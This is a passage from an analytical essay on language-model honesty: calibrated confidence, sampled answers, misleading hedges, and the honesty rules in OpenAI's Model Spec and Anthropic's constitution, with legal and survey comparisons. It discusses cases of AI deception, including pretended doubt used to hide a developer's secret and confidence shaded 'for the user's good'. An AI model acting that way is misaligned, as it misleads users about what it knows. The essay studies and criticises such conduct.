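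Other philosophers set different standards. Matthew Weiner (2005) argued that an assertion only has to be true, so whether "1887" is proper would depend only on the facts about the building. Jason Stanley (2008) required certainty. Igor Douven (2006) and Jennifer Lackey (2007) required that the claim be reasonable to believe. Lackey's best-known example is a teacher who is a creationist for religious reasons but tells her pupils that humans evolved, because she recognises that the evidence supports it. She doesn't believe what she says, so she can't know it, yet she seems to be doing her job properly. The reasonable-belief standard suits language models better than Williamson's, since it can be applied without settling whether a model believes anything. It also seems closer to what most people think. When Markus Kneer (2021) surveyed people in the United States, Germany and Japan, they generally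 judged that a speaker needs good evidence but not knowledge, and that a well-supported claim can be acceptable even if it is false.

Matthew Mandelkern and Kevin Dorst go further in *Assertion Is Weak* (2022), arguing that speakers constantly trade accuracy for informativeness and may assert things they are not at all sure of. If someone asks who will win on Saturday, a fan can answer "Arsenal" while giving Arsenal only a 50% chance. On this account, a model that answers "1887" without hedging is only giving its best guess, and the first step of the argument fails.

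That seems right for forecasts and pub quizzes, where everyone knows the answers are guesses. It is less convincing for the date of a building, because the date is on record somewhere and a flat answer suggests that the speaker got it from there. For questions like this, the reply still conveys that the speaker has good grounds for 1887 and no serious rival in mind. This is weaker than Williamson's version of the first step, but it is enough for the argument, because a year with a 19% share is a serious rival.

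### From a false belief to deception

The second step holds for the building, but only under some measures of confidence. A model that answers 1887 in every sample has no second answer to leave out, even if a fifth of the answers it gives this consistently are wrong. If anyone is withholding information, it is a developer who has measured that error rate and does not disclose it.

A general notice that chatbots make mistakes, like the one on ChatGPT's own page, is the same under every reply, so it can't help users tell a doubtful answer from one that is 99% likely to be right. This weakens one objection to the third step, which is that everybody knows chatbots make mistakes, so nobody takes "1887" as a sign of near-certainty. If a chatbot is right 90% of the time overall, a user who takes the notice seriously will expect a 10% chance of error, when the chance for this building may be 28%.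 The third step does depend on how people actually read flat answers, which is an empirical question.

The fourth step assumes that the model can tell what its other replies would have been. The open models that Kirchhof and colleagues tested mostly could not. But a developer can find out by sampling, so it makes more sense to say that the developer could have foreseen the false belief. This also answers the objection that a model cannot deceive anyone because it has no intentions. The user ends up with the same false belief whether or not the model has intentions, and the developer trained the model that caused it.

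Still, most definitions of deception require intending to cause a false belief, not just foreseeing it. A doctor who prescribes a drug foresees its side effects without intending them. Similarly, a company that trains its model to give short answers presumably doesn't intend for users to overrate them. By that standard, answering "1887" without a qualifier is careless rather than deceptive, much as the law distinguishes negligent from fraudulent misrepresentation. The excuse gets weaker if the company knows about the false belief, could correct it by having the model add "probably", and chooses not to because users like confident replies.

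### Lying and misleading

Lying usually means saying something one believes to be false, normally in order to deceive. The unqualified answer "1887" is not a lie about the building, because the model gives that year more probability than all the others combined. At worst it is misleading, which means it creates a false belief without stating anything false. In the classic example, Saint Athanasius, a fourth-century bishop, was fleeing by boat when pursuers who didn't recognise him asked where Athanasius was. He is supposed to have replied, "Not far away."

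Paul Grice explained how this works in *Logic and Conversation* (1975). Listeners assume that speakers are trying to be helpful and are following certain rules, which Grice called maxims. The maxim of quality is to say nothing that you believe is false or lack adequate evidence for. The maxim of quantity is to give as much information as the conversation needs, and no more. Listeners use these assumptions to infer what a speaker means but doesn't say, which Grice called an implicature. A user who reads "1887" can wrongly infer that the model has adequate evidence for that year and would have mentioned 1889 if it were a real possibility, although the model stated neither.

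The maxims can conflict. In one of Grice's examples, a man planning a trip through France asks where a friend lives and is told, "Somewhere in the South of France." The answer is less informative than he needs, so he infers that the speaker doesn't know the town. "The late 1880s" is an honest reply about the building because the user can likewise infer from the vague date that the model can't be sure of the year.

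In *Lying, Misleading, and What Is Said* (2012), Jennifer Saul disputes the common view that misleading is less bad than lying, which people hold partly because the listener draws the false conclusion himself. In one of her examples, a dying woman asks her doctor whether her son is well. The doctor saw the son the day before, when he was healthy, but knows that he has since died. Saying "I saw him yesterday and he was fine" seems no better morally than saying "He's fine". If Saul is right, training a model only to avoid false statements deals with just part of the problem.

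### When one user in five hears 1889

So far the user has received the dominant answer. But with ordinary sampling, if a thousand people ask about the building, about 720 will be told 1887, about 190 will be told 1889 and about 90 will be told some other year, all in the same assured tone. The 190 have more reason to complain than the 720, because they were flatly told a date that, judging by the model's own answers, has odds of more than four to one against it.

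A library clerk who thought 1887 was the more likely year but drew a slip from a hat before answering each caller would be behaving outrageously. Whenever the slip read 1889, he would be saying something he believed to be false. The model differs from the clerk because it arrives at its answer through the draw, without first settling on 1887, and nothing earlier in the conversation need contradict the result. "Lie" is therefore a strained word for what the model does. But the user is in the same position as the caller, and the developer, unlike the model, knows that the answers are drawn this way.

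Sampling also makes the answers less accurate. If the shares were calibrated, always giving the dominant answer would be right 72% of the time. A sampled answer would be right only if the draw matched the truth, which has a probability of 0.72² + 0.19² plus a little for the stray years, or about 56%.

A reply that mentions both years shows every user that there is disagreement. If some users are given one year and some the other, they can notice the disagreement only by comparing replies, and most users see just one. Even so, mixing the answers has an advantage over telling everyone 1887, because if 1887 is wrong, the error would spread with no competing answer.

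Adding a hedge to a sampled answer can make matters worse. The model may write "It was probably" before it samples the year. In some conversations it will then sample 1889, and the user will read "It was probably 1889", even though 1887 is more probable under the model's own distribution. To be faithful, the model has to match the hedge to the year it names, for example "I have 1889, but 1887 is more likely", and then it might as well put 1887 first. Models that reason before answering can compare the years before they write the reply, which should make it easier to choose the right hedge.

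### Hedges that suggest too much or too little

"It might be 1889" would be true even if 1889 had only a 2% share, because "might" only means that the speaker can't rule the year out. But a user who asks for the date and gets only this reply will assume that 1889 is the model's best candidate, so the reply is misleading in the same way as Athanasius's. "Probably 1887, though it might be 1889" uses the same words about 1889 without creating that impression.

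Emphasis can mislead even when a reply gives both years. If it mentions 1887 in half a sentence and then devotes a paragraph to a newspaper report from 1889, a reader would reasonably conclude that the evidence for the later date is stronger. A reply can just as easily mislead by ignoring the alternative. If the user asks, "Could it have been 1889?" and the model answers, "Guidebooks give 1887," the answer is true but implies "no."

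A model can also mislead by hedging every answer, including those it has good grounds for. Starting each reply with "I could be wrong, but" is literally true, since any answer could be wrong, and it means the model never strictly commits itself to an error. But "I think Paris is the capital of France" suggests a doubt that doesn't exist.

Hedging every answer also wastes the user's time. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, with a 99% chance of being right on 90 of them and a 50% chance on the other 10. On average it will make 5.9 errors, 5 of them among the 10 doubtful answers. If it hedges only those 10, a user who checks them will catch about 85% of the errors. If it hedges all 100, the user has to either check every answer or risk relying on them unchecked.

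### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published honesty rules for their models. OpenAI's are in its Model Spec, which OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls a formal framework for model behaviour. The first version appeared in May 2024, and OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* announced a major revision in February 2025. The A.V. Club's *OpenAI may now choose to remain neutral* highlighted "Do not lie" as a new principle in that revision.

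OpenAI revised its Model Spec twice more in 2026. On 18 August, according to its *Model Release Notes*, it clarified how models should handle false premises and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". On 29 October it reorganised the Spec around five values, set out in OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about.

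Unless stated otherwise, the wording discussed below is from the 27 October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec. It is probably still a fair guide to what OpenAI wants. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* compares the old and new texts and finds them similar in philosophy and in practice.

Anthropic published its current constitution for Claude on 22 January 2026 and uses it in training (Anthropic, *Claude's new constitution*, 2026). The wording here comes from the June 2026 version of Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*. Mowshowitz describes the Spec as a set of rules for action and the constitution as more concerned with character, but both documents are fairly specific about honesty.

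| | Model Spec (October 2025) | Claude's constitution (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding information | Counts as lying if it is deliberate and would materially change the user's understanding | Allowed when other considerations outweigh a "weak duty" to share |
| Confidence | Be forthright about it | Convey neither more nor less than the model has |
| True but misleading statements | Covered by a general rule against misleading people | Ruled out explicitly, along with selective emphasis |
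| White lies | Not allowed | Not allowed |
| Exceptions on instruction | Developers and users can override the rule explicitly | Developers can set a persona or restrict topics, but cannot order falsehoods that could deceive users |

The Spec treats an omission as a lie only if it is deliberate and the missing information makes a material difference (OpenAI, 2025). An unqualified "1887" hardly meets the second condition when the tourist asking about the building would be misled by only two years. The Spec also tells the model to leave out a detail it is unsure of if the reply doesn't need it, so a general description of the building could honestly skip the date.

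Anthropic doesn't class silence as lying, and it treats deception as an attempt to create a false impression, so an unintended one would not count. The flat answer instead conflicts with the calibration rule, under which Claude "avoids conveying beliefs with more or less confidence than it actually has". That rule has no exception for unintended or minor errors, so taken literally it also covers the tourist's question. But it depends on the model having a definite level of confidence, which is doubtful when its sampled answers imply a different level from the percentages it states.

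The constitution also addresses the misleading "might" fairly directly. Its forbidden methods of deception include technically true statements and "misleading implicature" ("implicature" is Grice's term). Its most relevant rule on sampling is that Claude's final response should not contradict its completed reasoning. If the reasoning ends by favouring 1887, a reply of "1889" breaks the rule, and an unqualified "1887" after a page of doubt comes close to breaking it.

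On constant hedging, Anthropic condemns "epistemic cowardice", which it defines as being deliberately vague or noncommittal to avoid controversy or placate people. A model that hedges to protect its score has a slightly different motive, but the calibration rule still applies, since it forbids conveying too little confidence as well as too much. In a passage on expressing uncertainty, OpenAI ranks a confident right answer above a hedged one.

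The documents differ most on pretended doubt. In one of the Spec's examples, a developer has built a bot called Fred on OpenAI's GPT-4 and doesn't want users to know. When a user asks about this, the approved reply is that Fred isn't sure. That is a false statement about the model's confidence, made on the developer's orders. OpenAI also wants the model to answer as if it didn't have the information when refusing would give away certain secrets. It calls some of these replies lies of omission, and considers them worse than refusing but better than revealing the secret.

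Anthropic uses a similar example, an assistant called Aria that a company has built on Claude. Aria may decline to confirm or deny what it is built on, but it must never directly deny being Claude. When a model declines to answer, the user can at least tell that there is something it won't discuss, which "I'm not sure" would hide. If a model sometimes uses those words to keep a secret, users have a little less reason to believe them when the model really is unsure. OpenAI could reply that such cases are rare, and its Spec does describe the prompts that probe for secrets as extremely unlikely in normal use, but a bot like Fred seems less unusual.

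Neither company allows its model to invent facts just because they would be useful. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* reports an example from the October 2026 Spec in which a user wants a $150 flight-change fee cancelled by any means, but the airline waives it only for bereaved passengers. The model may not invent a death in the family. It has to admit that it failed and ask whether the user is willing to pay.

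### Shading confidence for the user's good

A model could also misstate its confidence for the user's benefit. It might tell an anxious patient that a treatment will work when it will only probably work, or report 70% confidence instead of 90% so that a careless user checks the answer. There can be a good argument for doing this, based on the consequences.

Suppose a thousand users receive an answer that is 90% likely to be right. A mistake would cost half of them $100 and the other half $20. Checking costs $5 and catches every mistake. The first group should check, because not checking costs them $10 each on average. The second group should not, because not checking costs them only $2 each. Now suppose that users check if they hear "70%" but not if they hear "90%". The table shows the total expected cost, with a second column for the case where only 30% of users stand to lose $100.

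| Reply | Half have high stakes | 30% have high stakes |
|---|---|---|
| "90%" | $6,000 | $4,400 |
| "70%" (shaded) | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| "90%; check if a mistake would cost you over $50" | $3,500 | $2,900 |

The shaded figure does better than the honest figure alone in the first column, but worse in the second, where it sends too many people to check things that don't matter to them. The honest figure with advice does better than both because users can decide for themselves whether they need to check. That depends on users following the advice, so anyone who doubts they will can still argue for shading.

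A common reply is that people have a right to make up their own minds, and that a doctored figure takes part of the decision away from them. Anthropic builds this into its definition of deception, which covers false beliefs that a person has not consented to and would not consent to if they understood what was happening. The October 2026 Spec, as quoted by thezvi, similarly describes a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants as "substituting its own judgment, risking paternalism or worse". The Spec allows the model to point out consequences that the user has overlooked, but leaves the decision to the user.

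This reply is weaker when the user has agreed to the shading. Some people set their clocks five minutes fast to avoid being late, and this deceives nobody. A user who asks a chatbot to sound less sure than it is, as a reminder to check its answers, is doing much the same thing.

A model's exaggerations can also do more harm than a friend's, because the model repeats the habit in millions of conversations. Anthropic describes this as an unusually repeated game, where a lie that seems harmless in one place can damage trust everywhere else. Suppose that half of a model's "70%" claims are real and the other half are 90% claims that it has lowered to protect users. Together they will be right 80% of the time. Anyone who tests the model's calibration can discover this, and users who hear about it will start to read "70%" as 80%. Those whose answers really were at 70% will then expect 20 errors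 in 100 and get 30.

Keeping the shading secret would prevent this, but it fails a test that Sissela Bok proposed in *Lying* (1978), which is whether the liar could defend the practice in public to reasonable people, including those it deceives. A company that publishes its model's rules has to either list the shading, which lets users correct for it, or leave it out, which makes the published rules misleading.

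These arguments are compatible with caring about consequences, since someone who judges whole policies by their results could accept every point about scale and reject shading for that reason. The harder cases are those where a single comforting falsehood seems to harm nobody, like the one Saul's doctor might tell. But developers train a model's dispositions rather than choosing its replies one at a time, and a model that learns to comfort dying people with falsehoods may well tell falsehoods in other situations.

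Both companies accept that this means their models can offer less comfort. In the Spec, a user who has cheated on his girlfriend asks whether she will ever forgive him. OpenAI rejects the reply "I'm sure she'll forgive you if you're truly sorry", because the model has no grounds for being sure. In the approved reply, the model sympathizes, admits that nobody can predict her reaction, and offers to talk about rebuilding trust.

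Anthropic allows Claude to leave some things unsaid. A person facing a serious diagnosis may want to talk about it without hearing the odds that a treatment will succeed, and Claude can gently try to find out how much they want to know. Similarly, an owner whose pet has died of an illness that a vet could have prevented may ask whether they could have done something differently. Claude should not claim that nothing could have been done, but it can say that hindsight gives clarity the owner didn't have at the time, and that their grief shows how much they cared.

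This is also selective emphasis, which the same document forbids when it creates a false impression. Whether it does here depends on what the owner asks next. If the owner asks "Would she have lived if I had gone to the vet on Monday?" and the model's best estimate is that she probably would have, another remark about hindsight would suggest the answer is no.

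## When a less probable answer is worth mentioning

A reply can't include every answer that has some probability. For the building, it would have to list 1887, 1889 and every other possible year, and for a medical question the list could run to several pages. Whether to mention an alternative depends on how likely it is and what the user would do with it.

### Weighing a mention against its cost

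Mentioning an alternative prevents a loss only if the alternative is right, the user acts on the mention, and acting helps. On average, then, it is worth mentioning when

*p* × *a* × *L* > *c*.

Here *p* is the probability that the alternative is right, *a* is the chance that the user acts on the mention, and *L* is the loss the user avoids by acting if the alternative is right. The burden of the mention, *c*, includes the time spent reading it, any needless worry, and the checks it prompts.

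Suppose a pub quiz allows phones and a player asks a chatbot when the building was completed. Mentioning 1889 will rarely change the team's answer, because 1887 is still the better guess, but there may be a 5% chance that it reminds a teammate of the date over the door. If a point is worth 50 cents to the team, the expected benefit is 0.19 × 0.05 × $0.50, or about half a cent. Reading the extra words takes nearly four seconds, which costs 2 cents at $20 an hour, so the reply should leave 1889 out.

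An engraver who asks the same question is about to cut the year into a plaque that would cost $2,000 to replace. If there is a 50% chance that mentioning 1889 will lead the engraver to call the city archive, the expected benefit is 0.19 × 0.5 × $2,000 = $190. The call takes $30 worth of time, so the expected cost is about $15, and the reply should include 1889.

Suppose a user has a sore calf after a weekend of gardening. A strained muscle is by far the most likely cause, but there is a 5% chance of a deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot in the leg that can break loose and block an artery in the lungs. Assume that an untreated clot causes $100,000 of harm on average, that 40% of users would get a scan if the reply mentioned a clot, and that a scan costs $500 and the worry another $50. The last row of the table gives the probability at which the expected benefit of each mention equals its cost,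 *c* / (*a* × *L*). All the figures are invented.

| | Quiz player | Engraver | Sore calf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative | 1889 | 1889 | Blood clot |
| Probability | 19% | 19% | 5% |
| Chance that the user acts | 5% | 50% | 40% |
| Loss avoided | $0.50 | $2,000 | $100,000 |
| Expected benefit | $0.005 | $190 | $2,000 |
| Expected cost | $0.02 | $15 | $250 |
| Break-even probability | 80% | 1.5% | 0.6% |

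No fixed probability cut-off gives the right result in all three cases. A cut-off low enough to include the clot at 5% would also include 1889 in the reply to the quiz player. That reply should leave 1889 out, because the quiz player's break-even point is 80%, which no minority answer can reach. A fixed cut-off could still work in a product whose users all face similar stakes, such as a quiz app.

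The formula uses the chance that the alternative is right, which can differ from its share of the model's samples, but a rough estimate is often enough. If checks against known answers showed that alternatives with a 19% share are right only 10% of the time, mentioning the alternative would still be worth $100 to the engraver.

A plain hedge is sometimes as useful as naming the alternative. An engraver who calls the archive will also find out if the building dates from one of the stray years, so the call protects against the whole 28% chance that 1887 is wrong and is worth $280. "Probably 1887, but check before you cut" would prompt the same call without mentioning 1889. Naming the alternative helps when the user can act on it or check it against what they know. The engraver may remember seeing 1889 on the cornerstone. A person who reads "blood clot" knows to see a doctor quickly, but wouldn't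 know that from "I could be wrong about the strain."

Some users will switch to the less likely answer without checking it. An engraver who does this and cuts 1889 raises the chance of an error from 28% to 81%, at an expected cost of $1,060. The mention gains $265 on average from engravers who ring the archive, so it would do more harm than good if over a quarter of all engravers switched without checking. An AI system can reduce this risk by saying clearly which year is more likely.

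### OpenAI's ranking of right and wrong answers

OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec has a similar rule of thumb in its section "Express uncertainty". The model should communicate uncertainty whenever this "would (or should) influence the user's behavior", taking into account how uncertain it is and how much harm a wrong answer could do. These considerations roughly correspond to *a*, *p* and *L*, but the words "or should" make the rule broader than the formula. If an engraver never checks anything, *a* is zero and the mention has no expected benefit, but under OpenAI's rule the model should still make it. That seems the better policy, since the mention costs 2 cents and the model can't be sure that the engraver will ignore it.

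The same section ranks the possible outcomes, from best to worst:

1. confident right answer
2. hedged right answer
3. no answer
4. hedged wrong answer
5. confident wrong answer

OpenAI adds that this ranking should not lead the model to hide its doubts. The model should use reasoning and tools to become more certain where it can. By default, it should express any remaining doubt in ordinary language, using percentages only if the user or developer asks for them. For a leading guess that may well be wrong, OpenAI suggests "I think", "I believe" and "It might be", although "It might be" expresses a much weaker guess than the other two.

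One worked example of the ranking concerns MD5 hashes, strings of 32 characters that a standard procedure computes from a text. The hash of "hello" appears in many programming tutorials, so OpenAI approves of a model that states it flatly and counts adding "If I remember correctly" as a minor fault. The model has not memorised the hash of "gremlin", so the approved reply is "I'm not sure", with advice to use a proper tool, and a wrong hash counts as a violation even after "I believe". On a hard competition problem in mathematics, a wrong answer is only a minor fault if the model points out the assumption it doubts. This difference makes sense because a guessed hash has almost no chance of being right, while a worked solution may be correct and the user can inspect the doubtful step.

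The ranking gives only an order, so it takes numbers to turn it into a decision. Suppose the five outcomes are worth 1, 0.7, 0, −0.5 and −2, and the model's leading answer has a probability *q* of being right. The expected values are:

- flat answer: *q* − 2(1 − *q*) = 3*q* − 2
- hedged answer: 0.7*q* − 0.5(1 − *q*) = 1.2*q* − 0.5
- no answer: 0

Hedging beats silence when *q* is above about 0.42 (1.2*q* > 0.5). A flat answer beats a hedged one when *q* is above about 0.83 (1.8*q* > 1.5). At 72%, the hedged answer about the building is worth 0.36 and the flat one 0.16, so the model should hedge.

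Other values that keep the same ranking can lead to very different behaviour. If a confident wrong answer is worth −20, as it might be for the engraver, a confident answer is best only above about 98%. If a hedged right answer is worth 0.4, a hedged wrong one is worth −1.5, and the other values stay as they were originally, hedging is never the best choice. The model should then answer confidently above 67% and otherwise say nothing. OpenAI's ranking is therefore compatible with a model that never hedges, so the decision about when to hedge has to depend mostly on the instruction to consider the user's stakes.

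The ranking also has no category for a wrong first answer accompanied by the right alternative. If the building dates from 1889, "Probably 1887, possibly 1889" is clearly more useful than "I think it was 1887", but both would count as hedged wrong answers. Suppose a reply that included the right alternative scored 0.3 instead of −0.5. Naming 1889, which has a probability of 0.19, would then add 0.19 × 0.8, or about 0.15, to the expected value of the hedged reply. With a penalty of 0.05 for each extra answer the reader has to read, an alternative is worth naming once its probability exceeds about 6%. Without this penalty, a model could score 0.3 more often by listing as many years as possible.

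The ranking may no longer be in force after the 2026 revisions. In August, OpenAI removed outdated guidance for models that don't reason before answering, according to its release notes. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores como un humano* (2026) reports that in October the company retired most of its detailed style guidance, on the grounds that the best way to respond varies with the user's language, culture and preferences. That guidance could easily have included the default against percentages. Infobae's summary of the October changes does not mention the ranking or the uncertainty section. The new Spec still calls for honesty about uncertainty, but the exact order of the five outcomes is best read as OpenAI's position in October 2025.

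### Unlikely but serious possibilities in medicine

Courts have spent decades on the similar problem of how small a risk a doctor may leave unmentioned. The leading British case is *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Nadine Montgomery was a small woman with diabetes, which tends to produce large babies. Her obstetrician did not tell her that the baby's shoulders had a 9 to 10% chance of getting stuck in a vaginal birth. The chance that this would lead to brain damage or death was below 0.1%. The shoulders did get stuck, and her son has cerebral palsy as a result.

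Britain's Supreme Court ruled in Montgomery's favour, holding that doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of any *material* risk in a recommended treatment and of reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to consider it significant, or if the doctor knows or ought to know that this particular patient would. The two halves of this test resemble OpenAI's "should" and "would". The judges also said that materiality cannot be reduced to percentages.

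A risk can be material even when it is very unlikely. In *Rogers v Whitaker* (1992), a woman who was almost blind in one eye agreed to surgery on it after asking persistently about possible complications. The surgeon did not mention a roughly 1 in 14,000 chance that the operation would damage her good eye. It did, leaving her nearly blind, and the High Court of Australia held that the surgeon should have warned her. A probability that low would hardly matter for most purposes under the expected-loss rule, but a person with one working eye has far more to lose than most patients.

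These rulings concern consent to treatment, so they don't directly settle what a doctor should say about an uncertain diagnosis, let alone what a chatbot should say. When a diagnosis is uncertain, doctors use differential diagnosis, in which they list the conditions that could explain the symptoms and then look for evidence that tells them apart. They consider how dangerous each condition is as well as how likely. A clot can therefore stay on the list for a sore calf, even when a strain is much more likely, until an examination or test makes a clot unlikely enough to drop.

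If a few questions could change the 5% estimate for a clot, a doctor would ask them. Suppose a visibly swollen calf is four times as common in people with a clot as in people without one. Swelling then raises the odds of a clot from 5:95 to 20:95, a probability of about 17%. If the absence of swelling is 0.4 times as common in people with a clot, a calf that isn't swollen lowers the odds to 2:95, or about 2%. Even 2% is above the example's break-even point of 0.6%, so the reply should mention the clot either way, but the advice should be much more urgent if the calf is swollen.

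Doctors commonly give the likely diagnosis along with the signs that should bring the patient back, which British doctors call safety-netting: "This is probably a strain, but if the leg swells or you become short of breath, get help immediately." The patient doesn't need to hear every possible diagnosis. Suppose 1,000 people have sore calves and 50 of them have clots. If everyone gets a scan, 950 scans find nothing. If only people with warning signs get a scan, and those signs appear in 80% of people with clots and 10% of the others, 95 scans find nothing but 10 people with clots don't get one. Whether that is better depends on how scarce and expensive scans are.

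### When the stakes are unknown

A model usually can't tell whether an engraver or a quiz player is asking, because both may type the same question. It can still use the expected-loss rule by applying it to the whole group of people who might be asking. In the example, mentioning 1889 costs a quiz player about 1.5 cents on balance and gains an engraver about $175. The mention is therefore worth making even if only one person in roughly 11,500 is an engraver and everyone else is a quiz player. More generally, a model that doesn't know the stakes has a reason to include a mention when it is short and a few users stand to lose a great deal.

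That calculation covers a single date. If a history of the building has 30 uncertain dates, few readers would read a second candidate for each one, so the model would do better to flag only the dates that someone might act on.

A model can learn the stakes from context without asking the user. In an example from the October 2026 Spec, which thezvi quotes, a user asks the model to order chicken pad thai, and an old email shows that the user has a severe peanut allergy. OpenAI wants the model to mention the allergy before ordering and ask whether to add a note for the restaurant. Infobae reports that the Spec also allows a model comparing job offers to rely on priorities the user mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, as long as it states those assumptions so the user can correct them. A model can do the same when it mentions an unlikely answer, as in "Since this is for a plaque, you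 should know that 1889 is also possible." The engraver can then see why the alternative appears, and a user who isn't making a plaque can ignore it.

### Long lists and paternalism

Adding a remote danger to a reply can make the more important warnings less effective. Suppose users divide a fixed amount of attention equally among the warnings in a reply. A warning about the clot alone has a 40% chance of prompting action, and the clot's expected loss (its probability times its loss) is $5,000, so the warning is worth $2,000. If the reply also mentions an equally harmful condition with a probability of only 0.1%, and so an expected loss of $100, each warning has a 20% chance of prompting action and the total benefit falls to $1,020. Under this assumption, adding any item whose expected loss is below the average of those already listed makes the reply worse, even if reading it takes no time.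 Real readers won't divide their attention so evenly, but a twelfth warning very likely takes some attention from the first.

Mentioning a less probable answer can also cause harm directly. Mondaini and colleagues (2007) gave the drug finasteride to men with enlarged prostates and told only half of them that it might cause sexual problems. After a year, 44% of the men who had been told reported such problems, compared with 15% of the others. Some of the difference may reflect a greater willingness to report problems, but if expecting a symptom can help bring it on, mentioning it can do more harm than causing a moment's worry.

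These are reasons to leave things out, and whoever decides what to leave out has some power over the user's choice. Montgomery's obstetrician said she didn't mention the risk because most women would then ask for a caesarean, which she believed was not in their interest. She was right that the information would change decisions, but the court treated that as a reason to inform the patient. The expected-loss formula can't settle this dispute, because it doesn't specify whose values determine the size of the loss. A developer that uses its own estimate of what is good for the user could justify the obstetrician's silence with the same formula.

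Every reply has to leave out almost everything that could be true. In *McCulloch v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), the UK Supreme Court left part of this kind of selection to doctors. It held that a doctor has to discuss only the reasonable alternative treatments, and uses professional judgement to decide which ones are reasonable. The patient then chooses between them. A chatbot could similarly use medical knowledge to rule out causes that don't fit the symptoms, but still mention a plausible cause even if the user might make an unwelcome choice.

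A model can also let users decide how much they want to hear. "Rarer causes are possible, and I can list them" is quick to read and spares users details they don't want. This offer is not enough for the clot, because a user who doesn't know why the rarer causes matter may never ask. If the user does ask "What else could it be?", there is little reason left to keep the reply short, and leaving out the clot would come close to lying by omission.

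### When the doubt is about the question

When a question is ambiguous, the user can clarify it in a few words, but more research can't resolve it. For example, "completed" could mean finished in 1887 or opened in 1889. OpenAI asks its models to weigh the consequences of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of a question, and to look for the missing information in the context or through a search before asking.

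Two of its examples call for different responses to an ambiguous question. When a user asks about popular colleges in Rochester, the model should assume Rochester, New York, say so, and offer to cover another Rochester. Asking whether the user means New York or Minnesota counts as a violation. But when a user asks who is on the roster of the Giants, OpenAI wants the model to ask which team the user means, since there are Giants in American baseball, American football and Japanese baseball. The model may skip the question if its memory shows that the user supports the San Francisco team. The examples most likely differ because Rochester, New York, is a much safer guess than any one Giants team.

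A clarifying question makes every user send an extra message, while a stated assumption does so only for users whose meaning the model got wrong. If 80 of 100 people who ask about the building mean the structure, asking leads to 100 extra messages, while answering "The structure was finished in 1887" leads to about 20. But the best reply here is "It was finished in 1887 and opened in 1889", which answers both meanings and is shorter than most clarifying questions. A question makes more sense when a full answer to each meaning would be long, or when a wrong guess would be hard to undo. It is also the right choice when the user has left out something the model can't supply. If a user sends a blurry photo of a pill bottle, OpenAI wants the model to ask for the name of the medicine rather than guess that it is ibuprofen.

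Clarifying questions may also lead users to check the answer less carefully. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Is That Clear?* with 180 people who used a chatbot to make three everyday decisions each, such as renting a flat or buying earbuds. Half of them answered two questions about their preferences before each recommendation, and the other half received the recommendation straight away. One of the three recommendations met all the stated requirements, and the other two each broke one. In the smart lock scenario, for example, the lock had to be installed within a week, and one question was whether participants wanted to install it themselves or have someone else do it. A flawed recommendation could respect that choice and still miss the deadline.

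The people who had answered questions felt better understood and were more satisfied. But they spent less time reviewing the recommendations, asked for fewer changes and more often accepted recommendations unchanged, including flawed ones. They were also more likely to accept an error on a topic the questions had covered than an error on another topic. Their general trust in the chatbot did not change, so a survey about trust would not have shown the effect.

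Zheng and colleagues planted the same number of errors in both groups, so the experiment does not show that clarifying questions leave people worse off overall. In ordinary use, the answers to these questions should prevent some errors. Two-thirds of the recommendations were flawed, which is probably far more than most users encounter. Zheng and colleagues chose errors that broke stated requirements because people rarely caught factual errors. In a pilot study with 21 participants, six noticed the broken requirement and only one noticed the factual error.

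If a chatbot asks the engraver "Do you mean the structure or the opening?", the engraver may assume the next reply is certain. The question clarifies what the engraver meant, but guidebooks may still disagree about when the builders finished. If they do, the reply should mention the other year: "The structure was probably finished in 1887, but some guidebooks say 1888, so I'd check with the archive before you cut."

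## How users understand stated confidence and how far they rely on it

When a chatbot tells the engraver that the structure was "probably" finished in 1887, the word helps only if the engraver takes it to mean roughly the likelihood that the model's record supports. Intelligence analysts and psychologists worked on this problem long before chatbots existed.

### What people hear in "probably"

In 1951, American intelligence analysts warned of a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would attack Yugoslavia that year. When an official asked Sherman Kent, a senior analyst, what odds the phrase meant, Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), Kent proposed giving such words fixed meanings. "Probable", for example, would mean 75%, give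 or take about 12 points.

Ordinary readers never adopted a fixed scale for probability words. The table shows some readings from Fagen-Ulmschneider's 2015 survey, as reprinted in *Probing neural language models for understanding of words of estimative probability* (2022).

| Expression | Median reading | Spread (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 95% | 10.9 |
| Highly likely | 90% | 8.4 |
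| Probably | 70% | 12.9 |
| About even | 50% | 4.9 |
| Unlikely | 20% | 15.0 |
| Improbable | 10% | 17.5 |
| Highly unlikely | 5% | 17.3 |

People disagree most about what the words for unlikely events mean. A spread of 17 points around a median of 5% means that some respondents must have answered far above 5%, since nobody can answer below zero. In the sore calf example, the chance of a clot was 5%. A typical reader would take "a clot is unlikely" to mean a 20% chance. "Highly unlikely" would be about right on average, but some readers would still get it badly wrong.

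The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, defines its probability words numerically, as Kent proposed. In its reports, "likely" means a probability of at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90% and "very unlikely" at most 10%. David Budescu and colleagues tested this scale on readers in 24 countries for *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (2014). Readers generally placed the words closer to 50% than the panel intended, so they took "very likely" to mean too low a probability and "very unlikely" too high a one. Adding the range, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)", brought their readings closer to the official scale. A chatbot could do the same by writing "probably (about 70%)". OpenAI's October 2025 default loses this benefit because it uses ordinary language unless someone asks for percentages.

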